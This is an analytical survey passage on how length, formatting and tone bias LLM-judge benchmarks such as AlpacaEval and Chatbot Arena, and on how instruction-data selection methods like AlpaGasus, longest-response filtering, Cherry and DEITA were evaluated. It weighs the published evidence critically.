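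Even by this fairer standard, the LC win rate underrates answers written with the enhanced prompt. People preferred these answers to ordinary ones of similar length 59% of the time, yet their LC win rate was 49.4%, about what it would be if the prompt had no effect. The correction seems to have removed credit for useful detail along with the bias. The LC win rate can also overrate short answers. Concise answers by Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B had LC win rates of 25.7% and 31.0%, but the raters preferred them to matched references only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the two methods equalise length differently. AdapAlpaca compares a short answer with another short answer, while the LC win rate estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

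Matching can directly test how much of a training gain depends on length. Hu and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. DPO lengthened the average response from about 190 words to about 275.

| Size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

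Between 68% and 84% of the gain remains on AdapAlpaca. But all the models start with higher win rates there, and a percentage point is easier to gain from 11% than from 7%. Only 53% to 67% of the gain remains when measured in log-odds, which account for this difference. DPO did improve these models, and length contributed between a sixth and a half of the measured improvement, depending on the scale. The length matching is also rough, since the references in the 200-to-400-word range average 355 words, which is longer than most of the answers they are compared with.

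Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a fixed length may change an answer's quality, and that GPT-4 Turbo both writes the reference answers and judges the comparisons. Choosing how much to write is also part of answering well, but AdapAlpaca and the LC win rate both leave that choice out because they compare models at equal length. A model therefore gets no credit for fitting the length of its answer to the question.

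### Style control on human votes

Human voters like length too. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, measured how much in *Does style matter?* (2024). By then Chatbot Arena ranked models with the Bradley–Terry model, to which LMSYS added four features:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_A - \alpha_B + \sum_{k} w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

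Here α is a model's strength, f_k(A) is the amount of feature k in A's answer, and w_k is the weight of that feature. The features are length in tokens and the number of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. All models share the same weights, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate φ for each model.

Length had a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z_k is a standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more lists wins about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, which tend to contain lists.

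Small weights can still change the rank of a model that uses a lot of formatting. GPT-4o mini ranked 6th before any correction, 8th with length controlled, and 11th with both length and markdown controlled. With the same corrections, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th and then to 10th. So controlling only for length, as the LC win rate does, leaves much of the effect of formatting uncorrected.

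Tone is another such feature. The operators of Chatbot Arena later added emoji counts and tone to the regression. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The preference for a positive tone remained when the formatting features were left out. Controlling for tone and emoji as well as style lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

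Flattery is harder to control for in these regressions. A label for tone will identify gushing praise, but an answer of ordinary length that calmly agrees with a user's mistaken belief looks neutral, so none of the regressions would correct for it.

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and called Arena since early 2026, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. It has released the underlying code as a package called Arena-Rank. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms. Like style control, they came only after someone had noticed the biases they correct. Arena had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons, and found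 that voters in these favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

### Where statistical correction breaks down

Dubois and colleagues show how length can stand in for quality. They took answers by GPT-4, kept the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's, and cut the rest to a few characters. The resulting set deserved a very low score, and its raw win rate was 3.7%. But because every bad answer was now short, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted an LC win rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first. This lowered the LC win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

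The same thing can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a model writes longer answers only when it reasons step by step, and the reasoning makes those answers better. LMSYS give this as an example of a hidden common cause of length and quality. The regression then attributes the gain from reasoning to length and removes it from the model's score. More data would not help, because length and reasoning always increase together in the responses. Only an experiment that varied them separately could distinguish their effects, which is why LMSYS named randomised trials as a next step.

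The opposite problem arises when a model's responses are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on every prompt. If the difference averages five times its standard deviation, tanh(Δ_x/s) is almost exactly 1 for all of them. The length term is then effectively constant, like the model term, so the data cannot separate their contributions to the score. The split depends mostly on the penalty on φ. A selection rule that made a model uniformly wordier could therefore preserve more of the model's length advantage than one that made it wordier on only some prompts.

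The shape of the length term is also an assumption. Hu and colleagues scored the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers that they had written for AdapAlpaca on ordinary AlpacaEval:

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The correction shrinks the spread from 50 points to 18. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, since GPT-4 Turbo may not write equally well at every length. But the raw win rate peaks at around 700 words and then declines, a pattern that tanh cannot fit because it can only keep rising or keep falling. Between the last two rows, the raw win rate falls by 4 points and the LC win rate by 18. Answers of 900 words are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, which average 364 words, so the regression has to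 predict results at equal length from few or no equal-length examples. That may explain the sudden fall in the LC win rate.

LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-token difference counts about 17 times as much between answers of 40 and 20 tokens as between answers of 520 and 500. In AlpacaEval's formula, the two differences count the same. Neither formula is obviously wrong, but they would correct the same verdicts by different amounts. Both also apply one length effect to all of a model's prompts, although Arena's experience with search suggests that voters' style preferences vary with the task.

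### AlpacaEval 2.0 in 2026

Researchers still used AlpacaEval 2.0 in 2026, for example in *AdaDPO*, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, and Han and Huang's work on instruction data. These examples don't show what share of papers rely on it.

Some researchers use the LC scoring with different prompts and a different baseline. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of DPO that allows for some preferences being stronger than others. They report raw and LC win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but on 425 examples from each of their own datasets, and against an instruction-tuned model instead of GPT-4 Turbo. They support the metric by citing the high correlation with human judgments that Dubois and colleagues found. That correlation came from 805 other prompts and a different baseline, with prompt difficulties estimated from more than 120 models,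 so it is weak evidence about how well the metric works for a handful of closely related models on new prompts. With 425 examples, a win rate near 50% also has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

AlpacaEval's prompts may be a less reliable basis for comparing models than Arena-Hard's. Liu and colleagues ranked 15 models by how well they wrote responses and by how well they judged them, using GPT-4o as the reference for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on Arena-Hard but only at 0.84 on AlpacaEval, probably because AlpacaEval's more open-ended instructions make the verdicts less objective. Imai and colleagues also measure how much more probable the trained model makes the response that people chose than the one they rejected, which requires no LLM judge.

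## Alpaca filtered by a model's score and by response length

Two early methods selected examples from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples. One kept the responses that a language model had rated most accurate, and the other kept the longest. With an LLM as judge, models trained on either subset beat models trained on the full dataset. This work dates from 2023 and 2024, and its base models are long out of date. It is still useful for studying judge bias because the second method selects for length, which judges of the time tended to reward.

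### Rating the examples for accuracy

Some of Alpaca's responses, all generated by text-davinci-003, are failures. In one example, the instruction is to design a company logo and the response is empty. In another, the instruction is to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, and the response begins with "Animal". In *Alpagasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to remove such examples without paying people to read the whole dataset. They gave each instruction and response to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), which rated the accuracy of the response from 0 to 5 and explained its rating. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5, about 18% of the dataset.

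The filter seems to have favoured long responses only slightly. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,000 of the top-scoring responses averaged 64 tokens, compared with 51 for the whole dataset. ChatGPT rated detail as well as accuracy, but a short answer to a simple question could still get full marks. It gave 5 to the two-word translation "Good luck" and only 4 to a paragraph on commercial and investment banks, which it rated as mostly accurate but short of detail.

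Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the selected data, with the same settings as the original Alpaca. The smaller model took 14 minutes to train instead of 80, at a cost of $4.78 instead of $27.31. They compared their models with Alpaca on 730 instructions from four test sets. For each instruction, GPT-4 scored the two models' answers together from 1 to 10, once in each order. A model won if it scored higher in both orders, or scored higher in one and tied in the other. A win in one order and a loss in the other counted as a tie.

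The researchers prompted GPT-4 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and "level of details". A judge with those instructions should prefer the more detailed of two otherwise equal answers, so part of any preference for longer answers came from the researchers' choice of prompt. This matters more for the second method, which was evaluated with the same prompt.

### How AlpaGasus compared with the full data and a random subset

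AlpaGasus, the model trained on the selected data, beat the full-data model on all four test sets at both sizes. It also beat a model trained on 9,229 random examples. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, AlpaGasus won 296 of the 730 comparisons against each baseline and lost between 220 and 228, a net advantage of 9 or 10 percentage points. The advantage was about the same against both, so the random subset and the full data were probably about equally good, and the gain came from the choice of examples rather than their number.

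The gain also appeared with other raters and criteria, though less consistently.

- With a threshold of 4.0 instead of 4.5, the filter kept 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the full-data model on only two of the four test sets.
- With Claude 2 as the rater, a subset of 8,000 examples beat the full data on three of the four. Claude 2 comes from a different company than the GPT-4 judge, so the gain does not depend on the rater and the judge being relatives.
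- When ChatGPT rated helpfulness instead of accuracy, 2,000 examples were enough to beat the full data on three test sets.
- On a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, the filtered data came out ahead on only two test sets. There were presumably fewer bad responses to remove.

Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 selected examples did worse than AlpaGasus, which used all of them. Matching the model trained on the full Alpaca dataset took about 6,000 examples.

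Chen and colleagues also tried a judging prompt by Zheng and colleagues with an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. AlpaGasus stayed ahead on all four test sets. But the prompt's criteria also include depth and level of detail, which usually take more words.

The filter had the unintended effect of removing coding examples at a higher rate than average. Chen and colleagues counted 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#, and the filter kept 85 of them. At the average rate, it would have kept about 127. The smaller AlpaGasus model matched or beat the model trained on the full dataset on 22 of the 29 skills in one test set, but it did worse on the other seven, including coding.

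Results on benchmarks with known answers were more mixed. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained on the selected data scored 46.12 on MMLU, lower than the model trained on the full data (47.89) but higher than the one trained on the random subset. So the examples selected by rating were more useful than average for MMLU, but not useful enough to make up for the 43,000 removed.

Chen and colleagues also filtered Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 examples written by people, down to about 3,000. These are the scores of the 13-billion-parameter models:

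| Benchmark | Random 3,000 | Selected 3,000 | All 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 44.39 | 46.92 | 46.13 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 36.15 | 36.37 | 35.80 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 31.61 | 34.24 | 26.94 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.98 | 14.92 | 14.63 |

The largest gain over the full data is 7.3 points on DROP, but random selection alone gained 4.7 points. Models trained on the selected data still beat those trained on random data on all four benchmarks, both here and at 7 billion parameters, although the gap at 7 billion was as small as 0.02 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even the 4-point difference in the table amounts to about six problems. The filter seems to find better examples than random selection, but the effect is modest. It doesn't depend on an LLM judge's preferences.

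### Keeping the longest responses

Instead of using a model to rate the examples, Zhao and colleagues sorted them by response length and kept the longest 1,000. They argued that a longer response contains more information, is harder to memorise, and teaches a model to stay on topic. The responses selected from Alpaca averaged 257 tokens, five times the average for the dataset. They did the same with the 70,000 examples of Evol-Instruct, the dataset used to train WizardLM.

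They compared the 1,000 examples with the longest responses to the full datasets and to two other sets of 1,000. AlpaGasus-1k contained the Alpaca examples with the highest ChatGPT scores. LIMA's creators assembled their set by hand, taking 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing the other 250 themselves.

Length and ChatGPT's score selected largely different examples. Of the longest 1,000 responses, 537 had a score of 3.5 and only 277 had the 4.5 that Chen and colleagues required. Still, the longest responses were more likely than average to pass the AlpaGasus filter, with about 28% passing compared with 18% of the whole dataset. They were also more likely to score below 4, with 55% doing so compared with about 25% overall. One explanation is that a long response has more room both for detail and for mistakes.

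AlpaGasus-1k is a weaker baseline than its name suggests, because it is close to an arbitrary ninth of the AlpaGasus data. Only 11 of its examples scored 5. The other 989 scored 4.5, as did more than 8,000 examples that were left out. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained on the 9,000 examples with the longest responses and compared the result with training on the full AlpaGasus set. Training on the longest responses won on all five of their test sets.

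GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,030 instructions. The Llama-2-7B model trained on the longest responses won 72.4% of comparisons with the full-data model and lost 15.2%. It beat AlpaGasus-1k by 67.7% to 15.8% and LIMA by 46.3% to 28.3%. The results were similar with Google's PaLM 2 as judge, at 71.9% to 7.3% against AlpaGasus-1k and 47.0% to 26.1% against LIMA. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on something specific to OpenAI's models, but both judges could still prefer longer responses. Zhao and colleagues gave them the same prompt, which included a request to rate the level of detail.

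Two results were less favourable to the longest responses. On Llama-2-13B, LIMA beat them by 44.3% to 36.2%. On Evol-Instruct, they beat the top-rated responses by only 38.3% to 35.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Evol-Instruct is a better dataset, in which ChatGPT's scores can identify good examples. The smaller advantage on Evol-Instruct could also be due to a smaller difference in answer length. With Alpaca, the model trained on the longest responses wrote answers 2.3 times as long as those of the AlpaGasus-1k model, but with Evol-Instruct the ratio was only 1.4.

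The full-data models and the 1,000-example models also had different training settings. Full-data training made three passes through the data (five for Llama-2-13B) and used at most 512 tokens of each example. Training on 1,000 examples made 15 passes, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and, except for Llama-2-13B, half the learning rate. These differences do not affect comparisons among the 1,000-example sets, but comparisons with the full data reflect the training settings as well as the choice of examples.

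*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) tested the same length rule with identical settings for every model. On Alpaca, the model trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses had a net advantage (percentage of wins minus percentage of losses) of 45 points over the model trained on the full data, so the unequal settings cannot explain that gain. Its advantage over the model trained on the 1,000 examples with the best ChatGPT scores was 41 points. Selecting by length also beat selecting by ChatGPT score by 29 points on Dolly with 1,000 examples, but by only 6 on WizardLM. About 70% of the instructions with the longest Alpaca responses are requests to write, generate, create or compose something, so selecting by length changes which tasks a model is trained on as well as how much it writes.

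### AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which average 2,049 characters. The table shows each model's raw win rate in percent, followed by the average length of its answers in characters.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca | 2.74 (586) | 3.42 (450) | 3.90 (556) |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 2.69 (745) | 4.91 (502) | 4.87 (540) |
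| LIMA | 2.74 (1,360) | 6.76 (1,197) | 5.64 (1,097) |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16 (1,810) | 7.13 (937) | 4.80 (1,104) |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 6.00 (1,732) | 11.74 (1,170) | 8.44 (1,646) |

On Llama-2-7B, AlpaGasus-1k did not beat the full data, and the longest responses beat it by only 0.4 points. Every model's win rate was near 3%, which on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 0.6 points, so the first four models in that column are practically tied and it is hard to learn much from the comparison.

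The two larger gaps are more informative. On Mistral-7B, training on the longest responses doubled the win rate of the full data but did not clearly beat LIMA. On Llama-2-13B, AlpaGasus-1k did as well as the longest responses, though its answers were half as long. It also scored about a point higher than the full data with slightly shorter answers, so any gain there did not come from length.

That tie on Llama-2-13B is hard to reconcile with the direct comparison, in which GPT-4 preferred the longest-response model to AlpaGasus-1k by 65.9% to 17.4%. The conflict is sharper on Mistral-7B. There, the longest-response model beat both AlpaGasus-1k and LIMA in direct comparison, but on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores each answer on its own, Zhao and colleagues report 5.80 for the longest-response model, 6.06 for AlpaGasus-1k and 6.18 for LIMA. Small differences on MT-Bench's 80 questions mean little,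 but if a lead of nearly 50 points in direct comparison reflects a large difference in quality, it should also show up in some other measure. A judge that compares two answers side by side, with instructions to rate detail, can easily identify the more detailed one.

The AlpacaEval scores are also raw win rates, not corrected for length. On Llama-2-7B, the full-data model's answers were less than a third as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, while the longest-response model's were nearly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Length control raised the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which gave short answers, and it would probably raise the full-data model's score more than the longest-response model's. If it raised the full-data model's score by half a point more, that model would move ahead.

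### The authors' case against length bias

Zhao and colleagues ran several checks to address the objection that their method merely exploits the judges' bias. They call the results "conclusive evidence" that length bias is not the cause, but some of the checks are much stronger than others.

The comparison with LIMA is one of the better ones because the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length, averaging 212 tokens for LIMA and 225 for the longest-response model. This is despite LIMA's training responses being twice as long as the longest in Alpaca. On Mistral-7B, the longest-response model averaged 184 tokens to LIMA's 208 and still won by 44.2% to 33.9%. Length cannot explain that win, but poor answers by the LIMA models may explain some of it. In one published example, the Llama-2-7B LIMA model listed the same restaurant over and over when asked for a Swiss itinerary. The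 comparison also does not explain why the method beat AlpaGasus-1k and the full Alpaca data, whose models wrote less than half as much on Llama-2-7B.

For those opponents, Zhao and colleagues tried to equalise answer lengths. With Llama-2-7B they blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens. With Mistral-7B they prompted either the baselines to write a certain number of paragraphs or the longest-response model to use as few words as possible. The table gives the longest-response model's net advantage in percentage points.

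| Opponent and control | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | PaLM 2, before | PaLM 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Alpaca, delayed ending | 57.2 | 48.9 | 71.4 | 49.3 |
| AlpaGasus-1k, delayed ending | 51.9 | 34.0 | 64.6 | 29.6 |
| Full Alpaca, prompts | 69.3 | 33.1 | 73.2 | 17.5 |
| AlpaGasus-1k, prompts | 52.9 | 13.4 | 60.3 | 18.9 |

Zhao and colleagues stress that their model still won every time, but it is just as important that the prompts always reduced its advantage, leaving only 24% to 48% of it.

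Forcing a model to keep writing is an unfair way to equalise length. The full-data model normally wrote 86 tokens. If it has finished its answer by then and cannot stop, it has to repeat itself or wander off the subject. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, which Shen cites, repetitive answers misled GPT-4 only 8% of the time but misled ChatGPT and Claude more than 90% of the time. The forced answers were probably worse than the originals, and with GPT-4 as judge this would preserve the rival's advantage for the wrong reason. The lengths also did not always match, with AlpaGasus-1k reaching 153 tokens and the longest-response model 202. The longest-response model wrote 225 tokens without any minimum, so some other setting must have changed as well.

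Prompts are a more natural way to control length, and they brought the average lengths to within about 10% of each other, but they can still affect quality. Asking for more paragraphs may produce padding, which would hurt the baseline. Asking for few words may cut useful content, which would have hurt the longest-response model in its match with AlpaGasus-1k. If these effects were small, length accounted for between half and three quarters of the advantage on Mistral-7B.

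Experiments that raise the limit on answer length are much weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues doubled the limit on AlpacaEval from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The average answer of their best Llama-2-7B model grew from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, and its win rate went from 7.88% to 7.83%. They conclude that length alone makes little difference. But a higher limit only affects answers that had reached the old one, at roughly 8,000 characters, or four times the length of a typical GPT-4 Turbo answer. If those answers then ran on to the new limit, they made up about one in twelve of all answers. For Mistral-7B, where the average grew by 160 characters, the same estimate gives one in fifty. A model that writes 8,000 characters in reply to an ordinary question is probably stuck in a loop and would lose at either length. The experiment therefore shows that making a few very bad answers longer does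 not help, but it doesn't test how a judge responds to the difference between 90 tokens and 225.

The same problem affects the observation that, after the first passes through the data, answers became shorter while the win rate kept rising. The model may have been learning when to stop. Still, the observation shows that a higher win rate does not require longer answers.

Shen also tried a prompt that dropped "level of details" from the criteria and explicitly told GPT-4 to ignore length. GPT-4 gave the same verdict as with the original prompt in 94% of comparisons, which Shen takes as a sign that the choice of prompt does not bias the evaluation. But a biased judge that cannot follow the instruction would be as consistent as an unbiased one. Hou and colleagues saw the same stability in judges that clearly favoured longer answers.

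Shen's reading of individual answers is more useful. Shen sampled 50 comparisons that the longest-response model had won. In 33 of them, both answers carried out the instruction about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those answers more helpful. In another four, GPT-4 preferred a worse answer because of its detail. This is weak evidence, because Shen was the only reader, had proposed the method, and sampled only wins. Still, it suggests that GPT-4 was mostly rewarding detail, and that much of this detail was useful. Chen's and Zhao's groups also ran human studies, which are covered in the later discussion of human judges.

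### Summaries and factual tests

Zhao and colleagues also ran tests that need no LLM judge. Three were summarization tasks, scored by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. The longest-response model beat AlpaGasus-1k on two tasks and lost on one, and both models averaged 15.7 across the three. The full-data model averaged 15.1. Training on long responses therefore did not ruin the model for tasks that call for condensing, but the ROUGE averages do not show the judges' very strong preference for it over AlpaGasus-1k.

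It has none in the factual tests either. These are Llama-2-7B's scores:

| Training data | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 53.0 | 46.6 | 39.0 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| Full Alpaca | 53.9 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 57.2 | 46.9 | 41.8 | 71.7 | 54.4 |
| Longest 1,000 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| LIMA | 56.4 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 71.8 | 55.9 |
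| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 56.7 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 72.5 | 56.4 |

The model trained on the longest responses did worse than AlpaGasus-1k on three of the four tests and worse than LIMA on all four. Zhao and colleagues say their models outperform the baselines across datasets, tasks and methods of evaluation. In this table, only the model trained on the rewritten data had a higher average than the baselines, and AlpaGasus-1k was still slightly ahead of it on ARC and MMLU.

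The length rule did better in Shen's experiment, where training on the longest responses beat training on the top-rated ones on all seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, with an average of 49.9 compared with 48.1. Nearly half of the difference came from BBH, where the scores were 41.3 and 35.7. On MMLU, selecting by length did better than selecting by ChatGPT's scores in Shen's experiment but worse in Zhao's. The two experiments used different training settings, and gaps of about a point may disappear when the settings change. Together, the objective tests suggest that the longest responses are decent training data, but not that they beat AlpaGasus-1k by anything close to the margin in GPT-4's judgments.

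### Rewriting the longest responses

The best results in *Long Is More for Alignment* come from a second step, which rewrites the selected responses. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each of the 1,000 longest examples and told it to act as a "picky assistant". It had to explain why the response was not good, then write a better one with the same content. The prompt suggested adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points, or using "comprehensive words".

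Rewriting nearly doubled the Llama-2-7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval, from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. The training responses also became shorter, from 257 to 244 tokens. With Evol-Instruct, the win rate rose from 4.09% to 5.12% although the answers shrank by almost a third. Longer answers therefore don't explain the improvement in these two cases. They may have helped on the other base models, as answers grew by 25% on Mistral-7B and by 49% on Llama-2-13B. NEFTune, which adds random noise to the model's inputs during training, raised the Llama-2-7B score further to 7.88% but made little difference to the other two models.

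An improvement at constant length could still come from style. The prompt called for bullet points and had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise each response for its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. The first four were also the judge's criteria in the direct comparisons. Rewriting therefore tailored the training data to the judge's instructions, so it is unsurprising that the rewritten data beat LIMA on all three base models, winning about 60% of comparisons and losing about 20%. The close relation between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the GPT-4 judge is unlikely to be the main reason, because PaLM 2, which belongs to a different model family, preferred the rewritten data to LIMA by even wider margins.

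Rewriting also raised the average score on the factual tests from 54.1 to 56.4. This is evidence of a real improvement, because the tests are multiple-choice and formatting such as bullet points doesn't affect the score. More than half of the rise came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but the other three scores went up as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have corrected errors as it rewrote the answers, or its cleaner answers may have been better examples to learn from.

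The headline results combine the gain from selecting examples by length with the gain from rewriting them. Llama-2-7B scored 3.26 points higher on AlpacaEval when trained on the rewritten data than when trained on the full dataset, and selection by length contributed 0.42 of those points. It contributed 0.90 of 4.54 points on Llama-2-13B and 3.71 of 8.32 on Mistral-7B. It is also unclear whether the examples had to be long before they were rewritten. Testing this would require rewriting 1,000 random examples in the same way and training on those.

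The paper's appendix reports a comparison close to this. An earlier project had used ChatGPT to rewrite all 52,000 Alpaca examples, with a different prompt and no selection. A Llama-2-7B model trained on the result had an AlpacaEval win rate of 5.93%, with answers of 1,470 characters. Training on only the 1,000 longest examples, also rewritten, gave 6.00% and 1,732 characters. The smaller set did better on objective tests, averaging 61.2 against 59.3 across five, and is far cheaper to produce. But on AlpacaEval, rewriting everything worked as well as rewriting only the longest responses.

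## Selection methods compared with random subsets

In Chen and colleagues' tests, AlpaGasus beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Researchers more often compare a selection method only with the full dataset, so *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared random subsets with those chosen by four methods: AlpaGasus, Cherry, DEITA, and selecting the longest responses.

### How Cherry and DEITA choose examples

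Cherry, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *From Quantity to Quality*, keeps examples in which the instruction gives the model little help in predicting the response. It first sorts the instructions into 100 clusters and takes ten examples from each. One pass of training on these 1,000 examples gives the base model a rough ability to follow instructions. This model then calculates an instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score for every example:

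$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{s(y\mid x)}{s(y)},\qquad s(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

N is the number of tokens in the response y, and s(y) is the same average loss without the instruction x. Suppose a response has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If the instruction lowers the loss to 0.8, the IFD score is 0.4, and the model can already predict the response well from the instruction. If the loss only falls to 1.8, the score is 0.9 and the example counts as difficult. Cherry keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the response harder to predict, so the two are probably mismatched.

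Cherry used 5% of Alpaca and raised LLaMA-7B's score on the original AlpacaEval, which has no length control, from 26.46 to 34.74. The model's score on ARC's science questions also rose, from 42.65 to 53.92, but its MMLU score fell from 41.73 to 36.51. With ChatGPT as judge, models trained on random subsets of 5% to 15% of Alpaca lost to the model trained on the full dataset. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports the same for random subsets of 1% to 15%.

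DEITA, introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), scores examples for complexity and quality. To build the complexity scorer, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times, making it harder each time, and then score all six versions together. This revealed small differences that ChatGPT missed when it scored examples one at a time. They then trained a LLaMA-7B model to predict the scores, so ChatGPT did not have to score the whole pool. They built the quality scorer the same way, using responses that ChatGPT had repeatedly improved, partly by adding depth and detail. DEITA selects examples from the highest score down, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen.

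A scorer that learned from added detail may favour long responses, as many LLM judges of the time did. Liu and colleagues' own results make this a reasonable worry. They trained LLaMA-13B on 6,000 examples from each of two pools and had GPT-4 score the models on MT-Bench:

| Selection rule | Higher-quality pool | Lower-quality pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
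| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

On the lower-quality pool, selecting the longest responses worked as well as using DEITA's quality scorer. The random baseline is also unstable. Liu and colleagues report a score of 4.93 for 6,000 random examples in one comparison, but 4.34 for the same number from the same pool in a separate comparison of diversity filters. This difference of about 0.6 is as large as many of the gains in the table.

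### Four methods on four datasets

Diddee and Ippolito applied the four methods to Alpaca, Evol-Instruct, Dolly and FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks written as instructions. They trained LLaMA-7B on selections of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Including the random baselines, they tested more than 60 configurations, each on four benchmarks.

For AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model trained on selected data directly with models trained on equally large random subsets of the same dataset. A length-controlled (LC) win rate of 50% therefore means that selection did no better than random sampling. Only DEITA stayed above 50% in every configuration, and its lead was smaller with 10,000 examples than with 5,000.

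The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of examples selected. On Dolly, Cherry was the best method with a smaller subset and the worst with 10,000 examples. But Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half of their contents. Models trained on such similar data should perform similarly, so chance could easily change their ranking. To save money, Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 2.9 percentage points.

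The other benchmarks gave different pictures:

- On MMLU alone, random subsets did worst. On the average of seven multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, they were competitive with the selection methods.
- On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, the full dataset beat every subset, selected or random.
- On IFEval, a program checks whether responses meet requirements such as a minimum number of words. Random subsets were again competitive, although the random average included subsets drawn only from examples that none of the methods had chosen.

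In most evaluations, the leftover subsets produced worse models than either the selection methods or ordinary random sampling. So the methods must be selecting some useful examples, even if an ordinary random subset contains enough of them to do nearly as well.

### When the judge and the program disagree

Among models trained on selected data, AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy were only weakly correlated at the smallest budget. Diddee and Ippolito describe the correlation at the largest budget as "almost negative". So a selection method that scored well with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge did not reliably produce models that were better at following instructions a program could check.

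Judge bias could cause this, since the LC win rate does not correct for tone or formatting. The two benchmarks also test different skills. A model can get better at planning a holiday, which would raise its AlpacaEval score, without getting better at counting its words.

Measurement noise would also weaken the correlation. Suppose the models' true scores on both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 2 points and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 3. Even if the true scores were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be only about 0.3. Diddee and Ippolito's experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they did not do any human evaluation, which might have helped.

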